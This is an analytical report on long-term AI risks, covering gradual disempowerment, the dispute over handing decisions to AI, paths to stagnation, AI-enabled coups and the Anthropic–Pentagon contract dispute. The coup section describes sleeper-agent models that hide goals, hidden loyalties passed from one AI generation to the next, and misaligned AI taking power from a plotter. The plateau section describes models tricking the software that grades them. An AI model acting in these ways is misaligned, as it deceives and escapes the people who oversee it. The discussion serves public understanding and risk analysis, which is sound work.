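The Remote Labor Index tests how much paid work AI can take over. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and their score is the share of projects on which evaluators consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

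A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months makes the wage-cap example much less hypothetical for this kind of work. But the best model still fails on more than half of the projects, so clients have to check everything it delivers, which adds to the cost. The index also leaves out physical work and most of what people do in a permanent job, such as dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes.

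Employment figures would show whether firms are acting on these abilities. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms since late 2022. Older workers in those occupations saw no similar fall, and pay changed little. If AI was the cause, firms responded by hiring fewer beginners rather than cutting wages, so average pay may be a poor early warning. However, interest rates rose and technology hiring slumped at around the same time, which could also explain the fall. The data also predate the sharp rise in the Remote Labor Index.

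None of this measures influence directly. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence like the comparison with rentier states. That criticism still holds, because nobody has shown that automation has already made a government less responsive to its citizens.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should deliberately hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver would lead to more deaths once AI is demonstrably safer. Dario Amodei said in February that people would want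 to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Amodei replied on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it should do some tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

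Observers disagree about what Amodei believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for a handover and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

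Whether people gradually lose influence depends partly on whether governing can be kept separate from carrying out tasks. Drafting a tax law, dividing a hospital budget and choosing which companies to inspect are all tasks. If AI does all of these better than officials, governing may become little more than signing what it produces. Amodei says companies may need to slow or stop automation that severely disrupts jobs, or that lets AI build its successors without adequate human supervision. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further in principle and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Competition to build more capable AI would make such a limit hard to maintain.

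Many people in the AI industry seem to expect humans to hand over control to AI, even though they don't want this to happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard, he said that people share it because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who said he would prefer a different outcome to rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option. These are impressions from a small community, and Ball works for one of Anthropic's main competitors. Still, if the people who build AI believe nobody can prevent a handover, they are less likely to try.

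### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios treat people as onlookers. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, he argues, every feedback loop makes the problem worse and nothing counteracts it. But workers have resisted automation before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win protection from AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

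Jedlička expects politics to divide between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. Countries may also take different paths. The European Union's labour protections could soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party could control deployment more tightly. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of superintelligence provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development, so predicting an AI takeover could help prevent one.

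There are signs of such a reaction in the United States. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". But people oppose data centres partly because of electricity bills, so they may not go on to defend human decision-making.

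Jedlička's own examples also show the limits of resistance. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a government may come out stronger after crushing a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolution. Automation also removes the leverage that resistance depends on. The writers' strike hurt studios because they needed writers, and the workers in the wage example would have had to strike within five months. A strike could also give employers another reason to automate.

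The critique does make a smooth, unopposed decline hard to believe. Backlash is most likely to change the outcome if it comes early, while officials and employers still need people's cooperation, and if it produces lasting rules, such as limits on automated government or requirements for broad ownership of AI companies.

### Could AI represent the people it serves?

If AI reliably does what its users want, it could defend their interests. Everyone might have an adviser that reads every law, negotiates on their behalf and warns them when they are losing influence. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggested that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility (AI letting people correct it) addresses.

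Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers make AI loyal to its users. He expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily, and doubts that humanity would survive the result for long. Even an excellent, loyal AI adviser can bargain only with what its user has, so it may achieve little for someone with no property and no work that anybody needs. It would also advise each company to automate, because that is in the company's interest, even if companies as a whole would be worse off.

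To keep their influence, people would need some wealth or legal power that doesn't depend on their labour. Loyal AI could help by negotiating agreements among thousands of firms and checking that the firms comply. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent people and remain competitive, progressive taxes on AI revenue, rules that require human oversight, and measurements of how much influence people still have. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear which measures would work.

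Some people doubt that a peaceful loss of influence would be bad. Commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett compared such a loss to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, in societies that still needed human labour and so had reasons to look after people in general.

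## How progress could stagnate

Gradual disempowerment depends on AI that keeps getting better and cheaper, which might not happen. AI could level off for lack of money, chips, electricity or ideas. An accident or public anger could lead governments to restrict it. Or AI could work well while the people who rely on it learn less and think more alike. Any of these could delay progress by a decade, but permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense would require a halt from which humanity never recovered.

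### AI levels off

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes how progress might stall in a scenario called "The Plateau". Developers use up the good training data on the internet, and artificial data turns out to be a poor substitute. They then train models by trial and error, with software grading the results, but the models learn to trick the software. Investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company bets on a training run with five times the computing power used for any public model and gets only modest gains. AI shares crash and many start-ups close.

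In that ending, investors cautiously return during 2028 and AI is a cheap and widely used tool by 2029, so even this failure scenario includes a slump of only a year or two.

Much of the scenario has already turned out wrong. In it, progress has stalled by late 2026, AI agents lose track of long tasks, and talk of an arms race between the United States and China has faded. In reality, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, agents complete a far larger share of freelance projects than a year ago, and the race dominates policy in Washington. As in the scenario, models exploit flaws in the tests used to grade them, but this hasn't stopped them from improving. These gains are strong evidence that a plateau hasn't already begun, but weaker evidence against one in 2028, because growth can look much the same whether it is about to slow or speed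 up.

A shortage of money is the most visible threat to progress. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended the day about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026). It was slightly lower still on 4 December. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres.

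That is small compared with the dot-com crash, when the same index fell 78% between 2000 and 2002 and did not recover until 2015. Internet use kept growing throughout. A longer slump in AI shares would still matter, because it would make new data centres harder to finance. A shortage of chips or electricity would have much the same effect. At the growth rates quoted earlier, AI gains about 2.2 doublings a year from more training compute and 3.2 from better software. If compute stopped growing, progress would at first continue at about 60% of its old pace. Software progress would then slow too, because researchers need chips for experiments.

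A shortage of ideas would also slow progress rather than end it. With r = 0.8 in the earlier equation, software keeps doubling indefinitely, but each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last.

A plateau wouldn't necessarily remove the other dangers. The Centre for Future Generations argues that widespread use of existing AI would be enough to change work and culture. A government could also keep using today's systems for surveillance.

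### A clampdown after an accident or backlash

Nuclear power is a well-known case of a promising technology that stopped growing after accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and worse disasters followed at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 17.5% in 1996 to about 9% in 2024, according to the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025*. Nuclear output hardly changed between 2006 and 2024, while output from other sources grew.

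Accidents were only part of the reason fewer reactors were built. Reactor construction starts peaked in 1976, three years before Three Mile Island, and American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Even before the accident, reactors were costing more than planned, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

Not all countries retreated from nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, but France kept most of its fleet, and China went from three reactors in 2000 to more than 55 in 2025. Fear and high costs held back nuclear power in much of the world for decades, but neither came close to ending it.

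A country that gave up nuclear reactors could get the same electricity by burning coal or gas, but it might find no substitute for advanced AI. It would then lose more by banning AI, and its government would be under more pressure to lift the ban. An AI ban would also be harder to enforce because people can copy software, although the data centres needed to train the largest models are about as easy to find as reactors.

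Özcan and colleagues explore such a backlash in another ending to their scenario. A research collective breaks the safeguards of a powerful open model, which anyone can download, and unrestricted versions spread online. Hackers use them to launch ransomware attacks that overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local governments. After mass protests, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The ban shifts control of AI to closed-model companies, which continue to release more powerful systems and sell them as protection.

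The votes of 3 November 2026 show a developing backlash against data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on them in 10 American states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) gives the opponents' reasons as utility bills, water use and air pollution. Those are objections to having a data centre nearby, and a company can meet them by paying more or building elsewhere. If enough places refused, together they would limit computing power, though only in one country.

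A national ban would probably require a much worse event than any so far. It could also outlast its purpose, because officials who lift a ban are blamed for the next accident, while few people notice the benefits they miss if it stays in place. A planned slowdown could avoid this problem by specifying in advance the conditions for ending the slowdown.

### Models that learn from people who learned from models

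AI could also hold back progress even if AI itself keeps improving. Models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could leave a whole population confident in false beliefs.

In one mathematical model, a group of users and an AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI reports a combination of everyone's opinions, and the users adjust their opinions in response. They treat the report as independent evidence even though it is partly based on their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on again.

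Suppose the AI gives each of n users' opinions a weight of a, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of b, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each trip around the loop multiplies old confidence by n × a × b. The users eventually find the true value if this product is 1 or less, but settle on a false one if it is more than 1. At 1.1, fifty trips multiply an early opinion's weight by about 117, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later measurements.

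With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Millions of users wouldn't necessarily cross it, since people tend to give each opinion less weight when a group is large. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything AI learns without relying on human opinion, such as whether a proof is valid, which a computer can check. Moral and political questions can't be checked this way, so the loop is more worrying there.

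Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy had an opinion, scored from 0 to 1, on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority", the same model, that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Because one model was used for every role and the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, this result shows that the loop can work but not that people would behave the same way.

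Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Diversity in these areas fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. At all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, the trend in their main measure turned downward. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

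The drops after updates fit the hypothesis, but they may also have occurred because a new version attracts different uses. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of topics is also very different from a false belief that nobody can correct.

### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found at least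 one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so the patients may have differed. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have these growths, which makes the fall in detection more striking. But The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of only 25.3% for examinations with AI, which is below the rate before AI arrived, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can make a large difference to the detection rate.

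*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study at a single centre, found no such decline. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it between 2021 and 2023. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. Together, the two studies do not settle whether AI makes doctors worse.

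Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of a short-term effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three, with 1,222 people in total, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with twelve fraction problems, and then everyone did three more without help. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped 20% of them, compared with 11%. The researchers had excluded weak participants in a way that may have exaggerated the gap. In a second experiment that fixed this, the scores were 71% and 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

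How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The sessions also lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, too short to show the effects of years of use.

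Four trials published in 2026 lasted longer and took place in ordinary teaching. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers schools in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers schools in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested a course chatbot at the University of Maryland. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), university teachers designed their own tools. All four trials randomly assigned classes, grades or instructors. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of about 0.26 SD moves a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

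| Trial | Participants and length | How students got AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, eight weeks | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned and led | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools, two years | One click away during practice sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | 2,379 students and 30 instructors, one semester | Optional chatbot on the course website | −0.37 SD in grades across sections of the same course; −0.29 SD overall |
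| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students in 55 classes, three semesters | Tools their own teachers designed | +0.26 to +0.32 SD, mostly in supervised exams |

The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the chatbot (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). For those users to account for the whole fall of 0.37 SD, their grades would have had to drop by an implausibly large 2.5 SD or so. Chance differences between the 30 instructors are a more likely explanation. In Tennessee, too, the chatbot seems to have mattered little. Students wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and their gains resembled those from the same practice software without AI.

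In the two trials with clear gains, teachers built AI into their courses. Most of the teachers in the 19-university trial required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. That trial also assessed students without AI at hand, so it is direct evidence that using AI need not make people dependent on it. Its statistics can't show which course designs worked, though, and in Sierra Leone the strongest students gained the most. People can clearly learn more with AI, but many may learn less if society lets them use it in whatever way takes the least effort.

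Even widespread loss of human skill would not stop progress if AI could continue it alone. The danger is greatest if AI is good enough that people stop practising their skills, but still needs human experts to correct it or find new directions. A plateau at that level would combine two paths to stagnation, stalled AI and the loss of human skill.

### Does AI narrow science?

Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive almost five times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. The figures come from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), an analysis of 41.3 million papers. It also found that research using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other research, and that engagement between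 scientists was 22% lower. AI may therefore make science as a whole less varied even as it helps individual careers.

A narrowing of under 5% is small, and scientists who choose AI may already work on crowded topics. AI can also broaden research. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made it easier to study proteins whose structure nobody had determined. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on these proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins with known structures, but found no similar shift in early drug development. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) concludes that theory alone can't settle AI's net effect on creativity, because AI makes it easier to search near existing ideas but may discourage more distant searches. The evidence fits this conclusion better than it fits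 a general collapse of new ideas.

### What would make a slow decade permanent?

A slump in AI progress ends when its cause does. Investors return, new chip factories open, and public opposition after an accident fades as the voters who remember it grow old. For stagnation to last, something would have to keep every country from resuming AI development.

Competition between countries makes a lasting halt to AI research unlikely. Suppose ten countries have stopped AI research, and each has a 5% chance of restarting it in any given decade. The chance that none restarts is 60% over one decade, but only 0.6% over a century. A single world authority with the same 5% chance per decade would have a 60% chance of keeping research stopped for the century. Tokugawa Japan tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, from the 1630s until American warships arrived in 1853. A world government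 that blocked research would face no such outside pressure.

The calculation assumes that each country decides independently, which is roughly right for bans but not for causes that countries share. If most of the world relied on a few similar AI models, people everywhere could drift towards the same mistakes. A country that kept its own experts could still get ahead in engineering, where mistakes show up in failures such as collapsed bridges, but moral mistakes are harder to see. Slave societies were often rich and powerful, and competition did little to correct them. Lasting moral stagnation is therefore easier to imagine than a lasting halt in technology.

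### Stagnation without AI

Some people think stopping AI is the greater danger, because progress may already be slowing. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping progress steady would require research effort to grow by about 5.5% a year, slightly faster than it is actually growing worldwide. One proposed reason is the "burden of knowledge", which means that researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly as knowledge accumulates. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) finds that teams have grown and the topics of individual papers have become more concentrated, which partly fits this account.

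Population ageing makes it harder to add researchers. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline. Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) shows that if new ideas depend on the number of people and the population keeps shrinking, living standards eventually level off. Competition between countries offers little protection against this, since nearly all of them face the same trend. AI that could do research would remove the dependence of new ideas on population size.

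The philosopher William MacAskill (2022), in *What We Owe the Future*, argues that such stagnation would be dangerous. Humanity can already build nuclear weapons and engineer diseases, and a stalled civilisation might never develop good defences against them. If the risk of a fatal disaster were 1 in 1,000 each year, the total risk would be about 5% over a 50-year stall and about 63% over a 1,000-year stall.

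Whether science is stagnating is disputed. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), a philosophical study of how research fields get stuck, calls talk of widespread scientific stagnation "highly speculative". Falling productivity per researcher also doesn't mean that discoveries have stopped, because the number of researchers has grown. Ageing and the growing scarcity of ideas are slow trends, so they are a good reason not to give up AI for centuries but little reason to rush it by a few years, particularly if haste adds even one percentage point to the risk of losing control. If waiting carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, a ten-year delay would also add about one percentage point, so the case for waiting depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI.

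## How a small group could seize power with AI

Unlike stagnation or a gradual loss of influence, a seizure of power requires someone to plan it. Until now, that person has also needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decrees, and most of the population to keep working. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it after about six hours.

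Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without needing other people's help. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are best placed to exploit this. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for taking power, such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Today's systems have not reached that level. In early 2026, METR found AI agents much weaker at strategy than at engineering.

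### Why refusal matters

Suppose a leader needs 100 officials to carry out an illegal order, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI can do the work of 95 of them, the chance that none of the remaining five refuses is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

But officials don't decide independently. They watch one another, and few want to be the only one who refused a leader who went on to win. Suppose that half the time everyone expects the leader to win and nobody refuses, and the other half each official refuses with a probability of 10%. The average is still 5%, but the results are very different:

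| Officials needed | Nobody refuses, if they decide independently | Nobody refuses, if they share a mood |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |

In the last column, a large group protects people much less to begin with, so AI removes less protection by shrinking the group. This also helps explain why plotters try to make their victory look inevitable. The calculation also leaves out that a leader can choose loyal officials in advance or replace one who refuses, and that a public refusal can encourage others.

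If one copy of an AI model obeys a given order, the other copies very probably will too, so a leader who relies on a hundred copies is dealing with something closer to one official than a hundred. This could also work in people's favour, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to intimidate than any group of officials. Whether a model would refuse depends on how the developer trained it and who can change it afterwards.

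### Where the loyalty could come from

An institution could openly build AI that obeys its leader. Forethought expects pressure to make such systems follow the law as well, but a leader's orders can conflict with the law. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law is. Officers may not trust AI to decide that for itself, but if it deferred to a committee instead, the committee could use it to stage a coup.

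AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. In 2025, adding a hidden loyalty to a prominent model would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Once AI does most AI research, a chief executive might not need colleagues' help, and one disloyal generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next. Detection might improve fast enough to catch this, unless the auditors have weaker AI than the company they are checking. Anthropic had trouble explaining the biased reasoning of Mythos 5 even though nobody had tried to hide it, which suggests that detection is still difficult.

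A third danger is that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs, an intelligence explosion or a government merger of AI projects could leave only one or two leading developers. Within each developer, security rules may limit who can use the most capable systems, and automation may replace the researchers who now work with them. Some precautions against other dangers also concentrate access to AI. For example, if development continues during Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, the pause widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use.

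These dangers reinforce one another. AI that openly obeys a company's leader could help build hidden loyalties into its successors, and outsiders with weaker AI would struggle to detect them.

### Routes to power

A military coup becomes easier if autonomous weapons replace soldiers. The plotter might be a commander the weapons are designed to obey, someone who has secretly made the weapons loyal to themselves, or a group good enough at hacking to take them over. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so the plotter doesn't need to control the whole army.

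Someone could also build a private military force. Today that takes many people and a long time, so a government would notice. A company with automated factories and its own robots could do it faster and with fewer witnesses. This route is the hardest because it requires an industrial base that no AI company has.

An elected leader could seize power without robots by dismantling the checks on their office. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, but with cheap AI, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences while ignoring the same offences by allies. AI could replace officials who might object or leak, and it could help the leader find legal loopholes and write persuasive messages. The leader might then use an emergency to dissolve the legislature.

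This route requires the least new technology, so it deserves the most attention in the near term. Refusal also protects people least here, because many of the steps may be legal and there may be no single order that clearly calls for refusal. An AI trained only to obey the law might help with nearly all of the steps. Job losses, political turmoil, and citizens' loss of economic leverage through gradual disempowerment would make the attempt easier.

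### Misaligned AI and misused AI

The argument that a small group could seize power with AI resembles the one for a takeover by misaligned AI. In both, one side gains a decisive advantage through AI and uses it before anyone can respond. MIRI has to argue that training will produce AI with harmful goals. Some people clearly do seek power, so those who warn of a coup have to show instead that such people could get control of sufficiently capable AI.

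Successful alignment doesn't remove this danger, because a plotter needs an AI that faithfully does what one person wants. If alignment fails without anyone noticing, the plotter might seize power and then lose it to the AI.

Some precautions, such as tight security and searches for hidden goals, help against both misaligned AI and coups, but others seem to conflict. People who fear misaligned AI want it to accept correction and shutdown, while people who fear coups want it to refuse some orders, even from those normally entitled to give them. An AI could do both if it refused those orders but didn't resist being switched off. But a leader who can retrain the model can then remove its refusal, so the power to retrain it also has to be shared.

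### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it is to decide who sets limits on the military use of AI. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

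On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

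The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A Pentagon spokesman had already said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department was concerned that a supplier might interfere with other operations. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the department's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argues that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

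Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would allow too much. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found that once the military has a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down, or see how the military uses it. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a threat.

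On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic under a 2018 procurement law. The majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It answered the point that Anthropic can't alter deployed models by saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without bad intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering subversion and deception. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision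 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could make the law a tool for coercing suppliers.

The California ruling remained in effect after the appeals decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its supply chain, but the wider government ban is blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel decisions that had favoured the executive.

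The dispute bears on how well some protections against a coup work, though none of this was an attempted coup. Forethought had hoped that contract terms would restrain governments, because governments can't rewrite them alone. But the Pentagon could still punish a supplier that kept its terms, and Hegseth said it had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits. Stronger enforcement would have given a few executives more power over the military, which is dangerous too. If Congress set the limits, the choice wouldn't be left to either the company or the Pentagon.

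Federal agencies began complying with Trump's order the day he issued it, six months before Lin found it unlawful. The stakes were far lower than in a coup, and officials couldn't know how a court would rule. Still, their compliance suggests that officials are unlikely to refuse an order unless it is obviously illegal.

### Rivals, slow armies and failed coups

If several companies have equally good AI, each can check the others' models for hidden loyalties, and none can easily overpower the rest. The leading American developers are still close competitors, which protects well against a chief executive who tries to seize power, but less well against a president, who can buy from whichever company imposes the fewest limits. This protection could also disappear if an intelligence explosion gave one developer a long lead.

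Armies may adopt autonomous weapons slowly, because Anthropic considers AI too unreliable for them and the Pentagon says it wants people to remain involved. A coup by robots is therefore unlikely in the next few years. But a war could quickly change that, and courts may intervene less during one. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, partly because it did not want to manage military procurement "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

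Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. Attempts are rare in mature democracies, largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. This record is a poor guide to coups by machines that obey one person. But plotters could never fully test their systems before a real coup, which is a version of the problem MIRI describes for alignment. A cautious person with a lot to lose might prefer to gradually weaken checks on their power rather than attempt a coup.

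### Which safeguards exist?

Forethought proposes rules against using AI for coups, technical measures to enforce them, and enough outside access that no small group has the best AI to itself. Parts of this exist:

| Safeguard | What exists in 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses to help seize power | Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January, tells it to refuse even if Anthropic asks | It doesn't cover every specialised model, and training can fail in unfamiliar situations |
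| Limits in government contracts | Anthropic kept two | The Pentagon wants "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts |
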